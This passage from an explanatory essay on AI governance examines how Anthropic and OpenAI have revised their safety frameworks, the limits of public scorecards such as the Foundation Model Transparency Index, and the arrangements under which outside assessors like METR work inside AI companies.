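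Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to create a "forcing function". A company that had said it couldn't safely train a model without certain protections would hurry to build them. A company that can go ahead when rivals do has less reason to hurry. Anthropic hopes that setting public goals and grading itself on them can provide some of the same pressure.

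GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. GovAI welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

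OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision set stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the new structure was more sensible, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

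These exits are a problem when several companies have them. Suppose two companies each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases one without good safeguards. If either goes ahead, even by mistake or because it interprets "good safeguards" generously, the other no longer has to wait. Each can then correctly cite the other's release to justify its own. Rules that applied to both companies would remove that excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for governments to take a larger role.

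The timing of some smaller revisions also deserves scrutiny. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders in its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the main danger was many people getting around the model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger. That may be right, but Anthropic loosened the requirement just as it came into use, and it did not need a regulator's approval. Two months earlier, the company had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below, calling the promise unnecessarily complex.

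Anthropic's 2026 revisions tightened some parts of its framework and loosened others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it made five changes, at least three of which loosened the framework. Those three made the research threshold harder to reach, reduced the number of employees entitled to see a complete Risk Report, and allowed a report to be up to 30 days out of date when published. A fourth required Anthropic to disclose where it had redacted a report, which it was already doing.

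A company may publish much the same revision whether it is learning from experience or escaping an awkward rule. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the old rule was about to force a costly decision and whether the new one is equally demanding. By that standard, the change to the testing schedule looks like learning, because Anthropic cited a specific fault it had found in practice. Version 3.0 is harder to judge, because the obstacles it describes are real but its new reports and goals are less demanding than a promise to stop.

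### What the scorecards can measure

Researchers who grade companies on their promises usually have only public documents to work with. In the scorecard of White House commitments described earlier, a promise that a company kept without saying so therefore looks the same as a broken one. The count of Seoul signatories is more reliable, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it measures only publication, which is the easiest part of the promise.

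The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same limitation. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, which Stanford HAI treats as a sign that companies have become less transparent. The main gaps were in information about training data, computing resources and effects after release. But the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and graded several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

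New entrants can change an average substantially. Suppose ten companies had averaged 58 and slipped to 50, and three secretive newcomers then joined with scores of 10. The new average would be about 41 ((10 × 50 + 3 × 10) / 13 ≈ 40.8), and roughly half of the apparent fall would be due to the newcomers. The same caution applies to the index's rise the year before. Measuring how much companies changed would require scoring the same ones on the same questions each year.

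### Outsiders inside the companies

Checking whether a company follows its framework requires access that outsiders rarely had until recently. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of models before their release, but outsiders who test one model learn little about whether the company monitors its other training runs.

METR had more access for two reports in 2026. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. For that review, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

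In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to have outside assessors work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

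| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report | Redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to questions | METR tried to mark conclusions that relied on non-public evidence |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information from several companies | Companies approved which non-public details could appear |
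| METR staff at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Someone working inside a company might notice problems that a reader of its reports would miss, such as an unmonitored training run. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates that person's independence, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave. METR helped invent these frameworks, so it has expertise but perhaps also a reason to hope they work.

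The limits on publication could matter more than they appear to, because OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after suspecting it was Critical. If an assessor had found a serious problem in early August and agreed to wait a month before publishing, the public would have learned about it after the launch.
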